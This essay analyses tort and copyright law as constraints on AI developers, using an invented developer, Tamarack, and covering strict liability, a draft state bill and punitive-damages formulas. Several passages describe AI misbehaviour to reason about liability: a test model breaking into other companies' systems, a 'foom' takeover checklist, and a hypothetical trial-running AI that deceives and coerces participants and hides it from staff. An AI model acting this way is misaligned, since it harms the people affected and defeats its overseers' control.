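# Tort liability and copyright as constraints on AI development

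## How damages and permissions constrain a company

Tort law and copyright are branches of private law, under which people and companies can sue one another without a government agency taking part. A tort is a civil wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which the injured person can sue for damages. Copyright gives a work's author, or whoever has bought the right from the author, control over copying it. Both long predate neural networks, but they now affect AI companies. Families have sued over harm that they blame on chatbots, and González Salmerón (2025), in *Can Copyright Survive AI?*, counted nearly 40 copyright suits against AI companies in the United States since 2020. Some people who worry about where AI is heading see such suits as a way to make its development safer, or at least slower, without waiting for a regulator.

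How far lawsuits could constrain an AI developer depends on what tort and copyright claims each require. An invented company, Tamarack, can serve as an example. It is a frontier developer, which means it trains general-purpose AI models that rank among the most capable in the world. It built its latest model from several million books and much of the public web, and it sells access to other businesses. One customer, a boiler-repair firm, runs the model as a chatbot on its website. This makes the firm a deployer, a business that puts a developer's model to use. A homeowner asks the chatbot how to stop a draught near his boiler, and it suggests taping over the vent. When he does, carbon monoxide builds up and seeps into the flat upstairs, and the neighbour who lives there spends a month in hospital. Separately, a novelist discovers that her books are among those Tamarack copied. The neighbour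 may have a claim in tort, and the novelist may have one in copyright.

### What the neighbour has to prove

The neighbour never bought anything from Tamarack or the repair firm, so their prices don't reflect the danger to her. Economists call such a cost an externality. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, an interview on a podcast about AI safety, the law professor Gabriel Weil bases the case for tort on the idea that a company that must pay for the harm it does to outsiders will weigh that harm like its other costs. Weil adds that this works where the harm is concentrated, as when a driver hits someone, but not for harm like smog, because people can't sensibly sue every driver who contributes to it.

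She would ordinarily sue for negligence, which is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. She must prove that Tamarack owed her a duty of care, that it breached the duty by doing less than a reasonable company would have done, that the breach caused her injury, and that she suffered a loss. To prove causation, she must show that reasonable care would have prevented the injury and that the injury was not too remote a consequence of the breach. The judge decides what the duty is, and the jury decides whether Tamarack breached it.

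The classic test for breach comes from a 1947 case about a runaway barge, *United States v. Carroll Towing*, in which Judge Learned Hand put it as an inequality. Leaving out a precaution is careless if

$$B < P \times L$$

where $B$ is the cost of the precaution, $P$ the probability of the accident it would prevent and $L$ the size of the loss. Suppose a filter for gas-safety questions would cost Tamarack $200,000 a year and would remove a one-in-ten yearly chance of a $5 million accident. The expected loss is $500,000, so Tamarack should have built the filter.

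Courts apply this more narrowly than the formula might suggest. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, gives the example of a driver who runs someone over in an SUV. The court will ask whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk. It won't ask whether the driver needed so large a car, or whether the trip was worth the risk to everyone else on the road. A court in the neighbour's case would likewise look at whether Tamarack did the usual testing and fine-tuning, and would probably not ask whether it should have released the model at all. Weil expects a developer that takes all the standard steps to escape liability for most misuse, even if its engineers knew that the safeguards would probably fail. (That is a forecast, from an advocate of stricter rules who was writing in 2024, when few such cases had got anywhere.)

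Under strict liability, the plaintiff does not have to prove breach. Someone who blasts with dynamite or keeps a pet tiger pays for the resulting injuries however careful they were, because the law classes these activities as abnormally dangerous, meaning that they are uncommon and put other people at serious risk even when done with care. The plaintiff still has to prove causation and loss, and the injury has to come from the danger that made the activity abnormal, so a visitor who trips over a crate of dynamite has only an ordinary negligence claim. Judges decide which activities belong in the class, and Weil wants them to include frontier AI.

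Negligence and strict liability often lead to the same precautions, but they differ in how they treat the risk that remains once a company has done everything reasonable. Suppose a release would earn Tamarack $3 million but, even with every sensible safeguard, carries $4 million of expected harm to outsiders. Under negligence, Tamarack owes nothing for that harm and goes ahead. Under strict liability, it expects to pay $4 million, so it waits or drops the release.

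Product liability makes manufacturers and sellers liable for harm from defective products. The neighbour would have to show that the product was defective, but not that Tamarack was careless. The defect could be an error in making that particular unit, a flaw in the design, or a missing warning. For design defects, many US courts ask whether the maker could have adopted a reasonable alternative that would have prevented the injury, a test close to Hand's inequality. Others ask whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. Her lawyer might argue that Tamarack could have designed the chatbot to send gas questions to a human engineer, or that it should have warned deployers to keep the chatbot off the subject. She would first have to persuade the court that a chatbot is a "product". US lawyers disagree about that, while the European Union's 2024 product liability directive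 expressly covers software.

She could sue both Tamarack and the repair firm, along with any company in between that had adapted the model. Some US states let a plaintiff collect the full damages from any one defendant, which must then recover the others' shares from them. Other states limit each defendant to paying its own share of the fault. The first rule helps her if the repair firm has little money and Tamarack has plenty.

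### What she can collect

Compensatory damages are meant to cover the victim's loss so that, in theory, she is indifferent between being injured and compensated and never being injured. A jury can calculate her lost wages from payslips, but for pain and suffering it hears experts and chooses an amount. US regulators value each life that a rule would save at roughly $10 million. Tort awards for deaths tend to be lower, in large part, Weil says in the AXRP interview, because they leave out what the life was worth to the person who died. A developer that planned around expected tort awards would therefore give too little weight to fatal accidents.

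Punitive damages are awarded on top of compensation to punish or deter. A judge decides whether they are available, which under current law requires malice or recklessness. The neighbour would need evidence such as an internal message showing that Tamarack knew its model gave lethal advice about gas and released it anyway. The jury then sets the amount, but the Constitution's due process clause limits the ratio of punitive to compensatory damages. Damages of either kind deter a company only up to the amount it can pay, and it is judgment-proof to the extent that it can't pay.

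### What the novelist has to prove

The novelist has less to prove. She must show that she owns a valid copyright and that Tamarack copied original parts of her work, but not that Tamarack was careless. The U.S. Code's *Copyright Infringement and Remedies* (2010) treats anyone who violates one of the owner's exclusive rights as an infringer. An honest mistake can lower the award, but it is still infringement.

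Those rights cover copying, distributing, performing and displaying a work, and making new works derived from it, but not learning from it. González Salmerón points out that a person may legally read a novel, learn techniques from it and write a better one, even if the new book outsells the original. The novelist has a case because Tamarack's computers could not learn from her books without copying them.

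The fullest official account of that copying is the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3*, released in a pre-publication version in May 2025. The Office had not issued a final version by mid-2026, and even a final version would not bind a court. Copying begins during collection, when a developer downloads works, moves them between storage systems, converts them to other formats and saves filtered subsets. Deleting the files later does not undo this copying. During training, the developer copies the whole dataset onto fast storage and feeds it to the model in batches, each of which briefly reproduces the text inside it. It is unclear whether these brief reproductions count as copies, because a copy in law must last for more than a transitory period. One appeals court held that software in a computer's memory long enough for a technician to look at it was a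 copy, and another held that 1.2 seconds of video in a buffer was not.

Whether the trained model itself contains copies of its training data is a harder question. Training adjusts the model's weights, the long list of numbers that determines its output, so that each word that came next in the training text becomes a little more probable. The advocacy group Public Knowledge told the U.S. Copyright Office that the weights can't contain the training data, because those of the image generator Stable Diffusion take up 4 gigabytes and its training images about 80,000, and no compression could make the images fit. That rules out storing everything, but the Office replies, in effect, that a model can still have memorised some works. If it can produce a near-identical copy of a picture from only the name of the person in it, the picture must be in the weights in some form. The Office would therefore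 ask, work by work, whether the model has kept a substantial amount of the author's expression. If it has, anyone who copies the weights may be infringing too, including people who downloaded the finished model and had no part in training it.

Tamarack's main defence would be fair use, the US rule that allows some copying without permission. The U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights* gives four factors for judges to consider:

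1. The purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial. Tamarack sells access, which counts against it. It would answer that its use is "transformative", meaning that it copied the novels for a purpose quite different from the one they were written for.
2. The nature of the work. Novels get more protection than repair manuals.
3. How much of the work the user copied. Tamarack took whole books, though a judge may excuse that if the purpose really required it.
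4. The effect on the market for the work, or on its value. The novelist could point to lost sales, or to licence fees that Tamarack might otherwise have paid.

On the fourth fair use factor, the Copyright Office goes further than courts clearly have. It argues that large numbers of machine-written novels could dilute the market for a novelist's books even if none of them resembles her work. Lowenstein Sandler's *SCOTUS Ruling Re-Opens the Door on the Copyright Office's AI Training Report* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, notes that this idea is not in the statute's text and that controlling cases have not clearly adopted it, but that it could badly weaken the fair use defence if they did. The statute gives the factors no weights. A company can't be sure in advance whether its copying is fair, because the congressional report behind the statute calls fair use an equitable rule of reason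 that judges must apply case by case, and the first rulings on AI training, two of which favoured developers in 2025, have been closely tied to their own facts.

If the defence fails, the novelist can choose between actual and statutory damages. Actual damages are her own losses plus Tamarack's profits from the infringement. To establish those profits under the U.S. Code, she has to prove only Tamarack's gross revenue, and Tamarack must prove its expenses and how much of the profit came from something other than her books. Because her books are a few titles among several million, Tamarack could presumably attribute nearly all of the profit to other sources. Statutory damages avoid that problem because the court sets a sum for each work, and the novelist need not prove any loss. The sum ranges from $750 to $30,000, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful.

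The court can also issue an injunction, an order to stop infringing. It can order the destruction of infringing copies, along with the "plates, molds, matrices, masters" and other articles for making more of them. Congress had printing plates and film negatives in mind, but if a model's weights count as copies of the books it has memorised, the same words would let a judge order the model destroyed, or disposed of in some less wasteful way.

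### Paying afterwards and asking first

Calabresi and Melamed (1972), in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, gave lawyers the usual terms for the difference between these two suits. They write that whenever interests conflict, the state has to decide who prevails (the factory or the people who breathe its smoke) and how to protect the winner. Under a property rule, anyone who wants what the winner has must buy it at a price the winner accepts. Under a liability rule, anyone may take or destroy it if they pay a value set by a court or other public body, even if the owner would have asked for more. Under a third kind of protection, inalienability, the owner may not sell at all. An outright ban on some kind of AI model would work like that, since no payment could lift it.

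The main reason "Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability" gives for letting people take property first and pay for it later is that bargaining can fail even when a deal would benefit everyone. In its example, a town wants to turn 1,000 plots of land into a park. Each owner values a plot at $8,000, or $8 million in all, and 100,000 townspeople would each pay $100, or $10 million in all, so the park should go ahead. But if enough owners hold out for more than $10,000 in the hope of a share of the surplus, the total passes $10 million and the town gets no park. A court can break the deadlock by setting the price. It will sometimes get the price wrong, because an owner who would not have sold for less than $12,000 gets the market rate like everyone else.

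Accidents are an even clearer case, because under a property rule Tamarack would have to find everyone its model might injure and buy the right to injure them in advance. Nobody could run a company or drive a car under that rule. Tort is therefore mostly a system of liability rules. Tamarack may release its model without asking the neighbour, but has to pay her if it hurts her. Judges do sometimes order a defendant to stop, however. A judge may shut down a factory whose fumes are a nuisance or, if the factory is useful enough to the public, let it keep operating and pay its neighbours.

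Copyright is formally a property rule. Tamarack needs the novelist's consent, and she can name any price or refuse. The effect of her refusal depends on the remedy. If a judge will issue an injunction, Tamarack can use the novel only on her terms. If the judge awards only money, Tamarack can in effect copy without asking and pay a price the court sets. Injunctions are at the judge's discretion, and since the Supreme Court's 2006 decision in *eBay v. MercExchange*, a patent case whose reasoning courts have applied to copyright, an owner who wants one has to show that money would not be enough. Statutory damages fall between an injunction and an ordinary money award. The court sets the price, but it can set it far above any normal licence fee, and a company that expects to pay that much has good reason to ask first.

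Fair use goes further than changing the remedy, because it gives Tamarack the right to copy for free and leaves the novelist with no permission to sell. European Union law has no such general defence, but a 2019 directive permits text and data mining of works that the miner can lawfully access unless the owner has reserved the right, so an owner who objects must say so. A separate exception covers research bodies. A statutory licence turns copyright into an open liability rule, under which anyone who meets the conditions may use the work without consent at a price set by law or a regulator. Congress has created a few of these licences, including for cable television and recorded music, where it thought that bargaining with every owner was impractical.

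But the park is an imperfect model for AI training. The town needs every plot, while Tamarack can train without any particular novel, so one author who refuses can't stop the project. The difficulty is that there are many owners and they are hard to find. The venture capital firm a16z told the U.S. Copyright Office that nobody can identify the owners of much of the text on the web. It also raised this as an objection to a statutory licence, since the royalties couldn't reach those owners. Authors' and publishers' groups mostly opposed such a licence too, because it would take away their power to refuse.

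### Harm done and copying done

For anyone who wants to restrain dangerous AI, whether the law makes a company pay for harm or ask permission matters less than what triggers a suit. The neighbour can sue because a model hurt her, while the novelist can sue because somebody copied her books, however safe or dangerous the resulting model is. If Tamarack trained a model that could help someone make a nerve agent, but used only licensed and public-domain text, no author could sue. If it trained a model that writes only limericks on novels it had no right to copy, it might owe large damages. Tort law would expose Tamarack to liability for the nerve-agent model rather than the limerick model, but only after the model had injured someone. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell whom González Salmerón quotes, objects to using copyright against dangerous content because "Copyright was not built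 for that."

Copyright does have the advantage of applying earlier than tort. The novelist's claim arises when Tamarack downloads her books, before it has a model to release, so the claim can affect how much data Tamarack gathers and how large a model it trains. Tort law affects those decisions only if the company fears being sued over a later injury. But Tamarack can end its copyright exposure by licensing every book and web page it uses, and the same model trained on that licensed data would still tell the homeowner to tape over the vent.

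## The case for strict liability for AI developers

Advocates of strict liability think a developer will train, test and release its models differently if it expects to pay for serious harm even when no one can prove it was careless. The developer and its customers keep most of the gains from a release while strangers bear part of the risk. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, regards this externality as the core policy problem of frontier AI. Officials can't correct it with a tax because they can't measure the risk of each new model the way they measure a power station's carbon dioxide. But Weil expects that people hurt by a model will usually be able to trace the injury to a particular system and its developer, so lawsuits should still work.

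The reasoning behind strict liability for AI developers predates software. In 1880 an English court made the owner of a traction engine pay for a haystack that its sparks had set alight, though nobody had shown any carelessness. The judge said that if the owner's reward from such a machine "will not pay for the damage, it is mischievous to the public". Ramakrishnan (2026) quotes the passage in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* while arguing against strict liability for AI.

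### Two decisions under three rules

Suppose Tamarack is about to release a model that has a 1% chance of doing $10 billion of harm to strangers. For $40 million it can add a precaution that cuts the chance to 0.5%. The saving in expected harm is

$$(0.01 - 0.005) \times \$10\text{ billion} = \$50\text{ million}$$

so the precaution is worth more than it costs. With no liability, Tamarack would be spending $40 million for other people's benefit, and a company that cares only about profit skips it.

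Under negligence, Tamarack takes the precaution only if it expects a court to require it. A court probably will if every other developer already takes it. If the precaution is new, or only Tamarack's engineers have thought of it, the victims' lawyers may never learn about it. The victims would also have to show that the precaution would probably have prevented this particular accident. If it halves the risk, there is only an even chance that it would have, so without other evidence the victims could lose even after proving that Tamarack was careless.

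Under strict liability, Tamarack expects to pay $100 million in damages if it skips the precaution. If it takes the precaution, it spends $40 million and expects to pay $50 million in damages, for a total of $90 million. Tamarack therefore takes the precaution, even if no court knows that the precaution exists.

Suppose Tamarack is considering a further release that is worth $30 million to the company but would carry $50 million of expected harm even after due care. Tamarack can go ahead under a negligence rule, because it isn't liable for harm that remains after due care. Under strict liability, it would expect to lose $20 million on the release, so it would cancel or wait until the figures improve.

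*The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (Shavell, 2018) claims these two advantages for strict liability in general: it encourages every kind of precaution, including those that courts can't police, and it discourages people from doing too much of something dangerous. The example assumes that Tamarack's managers know the odds, that the victims can show its model caused the harm, and that it has $10 billion to pay them. It also includes only the release's value to Tamarack. If people who pay Tamarack nothing would gain another $40 million from the release, it would make society $20 million better off, but strict liability would still stop it. Weil proposes subsidising benefits of that kind directly, though Ramakrishnan doubts that any government could target the subsidies well enough.

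### Why advocates don't trust negligence

If courts had complete information, negligence would lead to the same decision about the $40 million precaution as strict liability. Shavell illustrates what courts can miss with the example of a construction firm that has an old crane. The firm might know that a new crane would be safer, but also that an injured person would struggle to prove that the old one needed replacing, so under negligence it can keep the old one.

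AI has fewer settled standards than construction. In 2024 the developer Anthropic wrote to California lawmakers about SB 1047, an AI safety bill that the governor later vetoed. The company proposed that a developer should share liability for a catastrophe if its safety plan fell short of best practices in a way that contributed to it. Weil pointed out that the same letter described best practices in AI safety as "the subject of original scientific research". A developer could follow all of them and still release a model that helps someone black out a city. Weil may want a developer in that position to wait rather than adopt any particular safeguard. In the AXRP interview, Weil's example is a lab that isn't confident in a system and waits six months for better interpretability tools, which are methods for working out what happens inside a model.

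Another argument for strict liability is that AI companies hold most of the evidence victims would need to prove negligence. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a briefing from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, makes this one of its main arguments. Victims can't inspect the design, training and safety decisions that they would have to criticise in court. Developers can also be slow to find out what happened. In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, Porcaro (2026) describes how an OpenAI model under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and of several other services. OpenAI took nearly a week to realise that it was responsible. But Porcaro also reports that OpenAI was testing the model with few safeguards, which would help a negligence claim. The incident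 is therefore better evidence that outsiders struggle to reconstruct events than that reasonable care would have failed to prevent the break-in.

Ramakrishnan accepts that fault is hard to prove but would solve this within negligence law. If a model plainly malfunctions, for instance by urging a user to commit suicide, the jury could infer carelessness from that behaviour alone. Courts already allow a similar inference when a barrel falls out of a warehouse window onto a passer-by. This would help many victims, but not those harmed by a criminal using a model that worked as designed. Making plaintiffs prove fault also has some merit, because it gives them a reason to uncover internal documents, and the embarrassment these cause can deter a company more than the damages do.

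The sharpest disagreement is over whether a developer can be negligent in deciding to release a model. In a July 2026 manuscript that Ramakrishnan quotes, Weil argues that negligence "has no purchase" on harm from behaviour that current science can't predict or prevent, because a court couldn't point to a reasonable precaution that the developer failed to take. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing the model can itself be the careless act. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan also looked for AI developers that had argued in their defence that nobody could have prevented their model's behaviour, and found none. In a suit over a teenager's suicide, for example, OpenAI answered that it had tested the model thoroughly.

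Ramakrishnan seems right about releases that no sensible company would make. Tamarack's further release is a harder case because the company has taken due care, the remaining risk is perhaps one in 200, and its lawyers can tell the jury about the people who find the model useful. A judge might even dismiss the case before it reaches a jury, because courts sometimes rule that there is no duty of care when the complaint is that a company made a product at all. So strict liability probably stops some releases that negligence would allow, but fewer than Weil's argument implies.

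### What developers would do differently

Advocates expect strict liability to lead developers to spend more on alignment (getting a model to pursue what its developers intend), on evaluating models and containing them during tests. They also expect developers to release models later and to build narrower systems where those are safer. Ramakrishnan notes that negligence is still the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers in the United States, so no one has observed how they behave under strict liability.

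Under strict liability, a developer that knows how to isolate its test machines from the internet will do so if the work costs less than the damages it expects to avoid. It will also delay a release when the expected savings in damages exceed the cost of waiting. If a six-month delay would cost Tamarack $20 million, and better tools would by then reduce the expected harm from $50 million to $25 million, waiting is worthwhile. Under negligence, Tamarack would wait only if a court might find the earlier release careless.

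Strict liability is less certain to produce new alignment research. Weil argues that regulators can make companies adopt established safety practices but have little power to make them look for new ones, whereas strict liability rewards any discovery that reduces harm. The model partly supports this, since a technique that removes $50 million of Tamarack's expected damages is worth up to $50 million to Tamarack. But it doesn't cover whether the research will succeed, or whether one company will pay for findings that its rivals can copy. Suppose a technique would cost $120 million to develop and would save each of five developers $50 million. It is worth $250 million to them together, but none of them would fund it alone unless it could charge the others. Weil concedes this and suggests prizes and public money for safety research.

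The prediction that strict liability would lead to more evaluation is less certain. A company that has to pay for harm has good reason to find out what its models can do. But test results showing that it knew about a danger are also what a plaintiff needs to claim punitive damages, and the worked example leaves that out. Whether strict liability would increase or reduce evaluation is therefore conjecture.

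Strict liability favours narrower systems only if they do less expected harm per dollar earned. That is easy to believe of a model that only reads X-rays. The idea that companies whose whole business is general-purpose models would move in that direction is a conjecture. Ramakrishnan expects a different narrowing, in which developers prefer business customers to the public and train their models to refuse to answer questions about things like the safe dose of a common medicine.

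### Dynamite, tigers and gas pipes

Judges could introduce strict liability themselves by treating frontier AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting. Many would start from the third *Restatement of Torts*, a summary of American law that courts often follow. Under its test, an activity is abnormally dangerous only if it meets two conditions: it still poses a large, foreseeable danger of physical harm when the people doing it are reasonably careful, and it is not in common use.

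Frontier AI doesn't meet the first condition as clearly as blasting does. Nobody disputes the danger of blasting after its long history, but the worst harms feared from AI haven't happened, so a judge would have to rely on forecasts. Renee Henson's article *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds* (2024) argues that the doctrine fits because AI's creators admit that even they don't know what the technology can do. That admission shows that the risk is uncertain, not that it is high. In an online reply to a critic, Weil maintained that the evidence does support a high enough risk, while conceding that treating any software project this way would be "a substantial doctrinal innovation". Porcaro, who also wants courts to extend the doctrine to AI, admits that it has traditionally covered injuries and property damage rather than stolen data or lost money.

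Strict liability also depends on who carries out the dangerous activity. The person who sets off dynamite is strictly liable, but the shop that sold it generally isn't. Ramakrishnan cites courts that refused to extend the doctrine to sellers of guns and other dangerous goods because the danger came from improper use. If a terrorist gets help with a pathogen from Tamarack's model, Tamarack looks like the shop. If the model breaks out of a test and attacks a hospital's computers on its own, Tamarack looks more like the owner of an escaped tiger. *Where We Are Headed*, an essay that opposes holding developers liable for their customers' misuse, accepts liability in a case of the second kind. Many real cases would fall between the two, because a developer that runs a model on its own servers can watch for dangerous customers and cut them off, which a gun shop can't do after the sale.

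Whether frontier AI is in common use depends on which activity the judge is considering. Weil argues that training is clearly uncommon because it takes so much computing power that few companies can do it. But under the *Restatement*, an activity can be common even if only one company does it, as long as it is pervasive in the community. Shavell gives the example of a gas company whose pipes run all over town. A model that millions of people consult on their phones is more like that gas company than like a quarry. Ramakrishnan adds that more developers, including foreign ones, will soon have models with dangerous capabilities, which would weaken Weil's point about training as well. This objection could decide the case in a state that follows the third *Restatement*, where common use rules out strict liability. Under the older second *Restatement*, common use is one of six factors.

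Shavell thinks the common-use condition is a mistake. If it makes sense to hold one person strictly liable for a dangerous activity, it makes at least as much sense when thousands of people do it and accidents are frequent. He found no other country that limits strict liability in this way, and traces the rule to the advisers behind the first *Restatement* in 1938, who appear to have invented it. That is a good reason to change the law, but a trial judge may not feel free to do so.

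### The Future of Life Institute's bill

A legislature can avoid the whole argument by declaring frontier AI abnormally dangerous. Future of Life Institute (2024) had already called for this in its recommendations on a Senate plan for AI, along with a presumption of negligence for somewhat less capable systems. In July 2026 it published a draft for state legislatures to adopt, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026). The draft would make frontier developers strictly liable when one of their models causes any of the following:

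- the death of 100 or more people
- substantial injury or illness to 500 or more
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or of other assets vital to the state
- more than $1 billion of property damage within twelve months.

Deaths and injuries count whether they come from one event or add up over twelve months, across all of a developer's models. A hundred separate deaths after bad medical advice could therefore qualify, although nothing about them resembles an explosion. Ramakrishnan objects to limiting strict liability to "abnormally dangerous capabilities" because nobody can say where finding a flaw in software stops and a dangerous cyber capability begins. The bill largely avoids that problem by looking at the size of the harm, but it pays for this by including disasters that began with quite ordinary abilities. It also creates a cliff, since the families of 99 victims would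 be back to proving negligence or a defect. (An Illinois bill that OpenAI backed uses similar figures for the opposite purpose, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). It would limit when people can sue over harm on that scale.)

The bill applies to companies that have carried out a training run of more than 10^26 floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. The number is in square brackets, so each state can choose its own. The bill makes this threshold part of the definition of a developer, although the Institute's briefing describes it as a limit on models. A company that has done one such run would therefore be liable for its smaller models too, if they were general-purpose and capable of causing a catastrophe. The bill would not cover a rival that built an equally dangerous model but had never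 done a run above the threshold.

The bill makes liability joint and several among the frontier developers that contributed to a model, so victims could collect full damages from any one of them. Businesses that merely use or adapt the model, cloud providers, end users and universities would owe nothing under the bill, though they could still be liable under other law. In Ramakrishnan's example, a developer gives a university a copy of its model, the university carelessly adapts it to diagnose rare diseases, and a patient gets the wrong diagnosis. Ramakrishnan finds it hard to believe that any court would hold the developer liable unless the developer had reason to distrust the university. But if 100 patients died, the bill would probably make the developer pay for all of them, and the families would have to prove negligence to get anything from the university.

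A separate clause deals with open-weight releases, in which a developer publishes a model's weights for anyone to download and modify. For five years after the release, the developer would be strictly liable for any reasonably foreseeable catastrophe caused by the model or by another model derived from it. This differs greatly from the law on blasting, because a developer that can't take back its published weights is in much the same position as the shop that sold the dynamite. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) doesn't go as far, favouring strict developer liability that is limited and exclusive and covers only a narrow set of catastrophic accidents.

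The Institute also complains that developers routinely use contracts to make smaller businesses take on liability for models that those businesses have little ability to test or fix. The bill would void any contract term that requires someone other than a frontier developer to indemnify a frontier developer, meaning to cover its losses. That would protect the boiler-repair firm, but read literally, it would also void Tamarack's liability insurance, because an insurer promises to cover Tamarack's losses. The drafters presumably didn't intend this, but the text has no exception for insurers. Weil's proposal, as described in the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026), would instead require developers to carry insurance, and more of it as their models became more dangerous.

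## Punitive damages for disasters no company could pay for

Even strict liability can't make Tamarack pay more than it has. If the company is worth $20 billion, it has no financial reason to care whether its model does $50 billion of damage or $5 trillion. Insurance raises that limit, but Weil says in the AXRP interview that policies tend to cover at most around $10 billion. In the worst cases nobody would collect anything, because the courts would have stopped working or there would be no one left to sue.

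Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters no company could pay for, and proposes charging developers for them before they happen. After a smaller accident that could easily have gone much worse, a court would make the developer pay for the accident and add punitive damages for the disaster it had risked.

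Weil uses "uninsurable risk" to mean the risk of harm so large that no one could collect the damages. The paper sets the threshold at $1 trillion, but in the interview Weil suggests starting lower and letting developers raise it by buying more insurance. A developer with a $100 billion policy would owe punitive damages only for the risk of disasters that cause more harm than the policy covers, because ordinary damages would cover smaller ones.

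### Where the idea comes from

Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, argued on economic grounds that courts should ordinarily award punitive damages if, and only if, the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. Suppose each chemical spill from a factory does $1 million of damage, but the victims can trace only one spill in four. With ordinary damages, the factory pays an average of $250,000 a spill, so it spends too little on prevention. If it has to pay $4 million for each traced spill, whether or not it acted with malice, it pays an average of $1 million a spill, which equals the harm it does.

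In a disaster that destroys the courts, the developer escapes every time. A bigger award doesn't help if no court will ever make one, so the charge has to fall on some other event. The economist Robin Hanson had already suggested this in a blog post, Overcoming Bias' *Foom Liability*. "Foom" is a nickname for a scenario in which an AI system secretly improves itself very fast, escapes its owners' control and kills everyone. Hanson is less worried about this than many people, and wanted a policy that would do a lot of good if the risk was high and cost little if it was low. Because so many things have to go wrong for foom to happen, Hanson expects many near misses for every full catastrophe. Developers would be strictly liable for the near misses and would owe

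$$D = (M + H) \times F^{N}$$

where $D$ is the total damages and $H$ is the harm to the victims. Policymakers would choose $M$, a sum above zero, and $F$, a multiplier above one. $N$ is the number of conditions on a list of eight that contributed to the harm:

- the AI was improving itself
- it acted as an agent
- it could do a wide range of tasks
- it deceived people intentionally
- its owners monitored it negligently
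- its values changed greatly
- it fought its owners for control of itself
- it stole other people's property.

If $M$ is $10 million and $F$ is 3, a $100 million accident with none of these features costs the developer $110 million. The same accident with four of them costs about $8.9 billion. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known people warning of such a takeover, said that if countries enforced the scheme worldwide, "I could see it actually helping."

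According to Weil, Hanson wanted to limit the discretion of judges and juries. Weil doubts that the checklist would limit it much, because several of the eight conditions are matters of degree. The checklist also gives every condition the same weight, and the resulting damages only loosely track how much harm the developer risked.

### Weil's formula

Weil's usual example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces some into taking part and hides this from the staff. Several become seriously ill and sue. The company can now retrain the system or shut it down. But when it deployed the system, it couldn't have been confident that any failure would be so limited. A system willing to deceive its overseers might have given no sign of this until it could pursue a more ambitious goal than finishing the trial.

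In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil gives the punitive damages owed to each plaintiff as

$$S = N \times \frac{C_P}{C_T} \times \frac{E_P}{E_A}$$

The symbols are:

- $S$, the plaintiff's punitive damages.
- $N$, the expected harm from disasters too large to compensate. (It has nothing to do with Hanson's $N$.)
- $C_P$, the plaintiff's compensatory damages.
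- $C_T$, the total expected harm from accidents small enough to compensate.
- $E_P$, the elasticity of the uninsurable risk with respect to the plaintiff's injury, meaning how far precautions against the injury also reduce the risk of disaster. If precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the uninsurable risk, $E_P$ is 1. If they cut it by only 10%, $E_P$ is 0.2.
- $E_A$, the average of that elasticity over all the accidents small enough to compensate.

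Suppose Tamarack's next model has a 1% chance of causing a $100 million accident and a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster. The disaster's expected cost, $N$, is $100 million. The accident's expected cost, $C_T$, is $1 million. If the accident happens, the victims' compensatory damages come to $100 million, which is 100 times $C_T$. With only one kind of accident, $E_P$ and $E_A$ are equal and cancel out. Adding up all the plaintiffs, the punitive damages are

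$$\$100\text{ million} \times \frac{\$100\text{ million}}{\$1\text{ million}} = \$10\text{ billion}$$

The $10 billion punitive award is the disaster's expected cost of $100 million divided by the 1% chance that the accident lets a court charge for it. Before the release, Tamarack expects to pay $1 million in compensation and $100 million in punitive damages (1% of $10 billion). The $101 million total equals all the harm expected from the release.

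Weil doesn't always divide by the accident's probability, which makes a large difference. In Weil's numerical version of the drug trial, 100 participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, and the system had a 0.2% chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected cost of the catastrophe is $2 billion, so each participant gets $20 million in punitive damages. The $2 billion total is right only if the accident was certain to happen. If its probability was 1%, the company would have expected to pay only $20 million in total punitive damages for imposing $2 billion of risk.

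The explanation of the formula has the same problem. Weil defines $C_T$ as expected harm, but then says it should be fairly easy to estimate because a court need only ask how much harm the system has actually done. On that reading, Tamarack's $C_T$ is $100 million, its punitive damages shrink from $10 billion to $100 million, and its expected bill is $2 million instead of $101 million. The formula works only if $C_T$ is what the accidents were expected to cost beforehand, which is harder to estimate.

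### Preventing only the small accidents

A developer could respond by preventing the small accidents and leaving the disaster as likely as before. In the AXRP interview, Weil imagines a lab whose tests suggest that a new model is misaligned. The cheapest option, which a badly designed penalty would reward, is to train away the particular behaviour the tests caught, but this almost certainly wouldn't fix the underlying problem. The lab could also go back to an earlier version and retrain, spend more on training the model against deliberately difficult cases, or wait until someone invents better tools.

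The ratio $E_P/E_A$ is Weil's answer. Suppose Tamarack's 1% accident risk is made up of two kinds of accident, each with a 0.5% chance and each doing $100 million of harm. In one the model miscalculates drug doses, and in the other it deceives the people supervising it. Suppose also that fixing the dosing errors does not change the chance of disaster, while making the model less deceptive reduces it in proportion. The elasticities are then 0 and 1, and their average is 0.5. The formula gives no punitive damages for a dosing accident and $20 billion for a deception accident. Tamarack still expects to pay $100 million in punitive damages, but all of it now comes from deception accidents.

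The table compares this with a cruder rule that adds $10 billion to either kind of accident.

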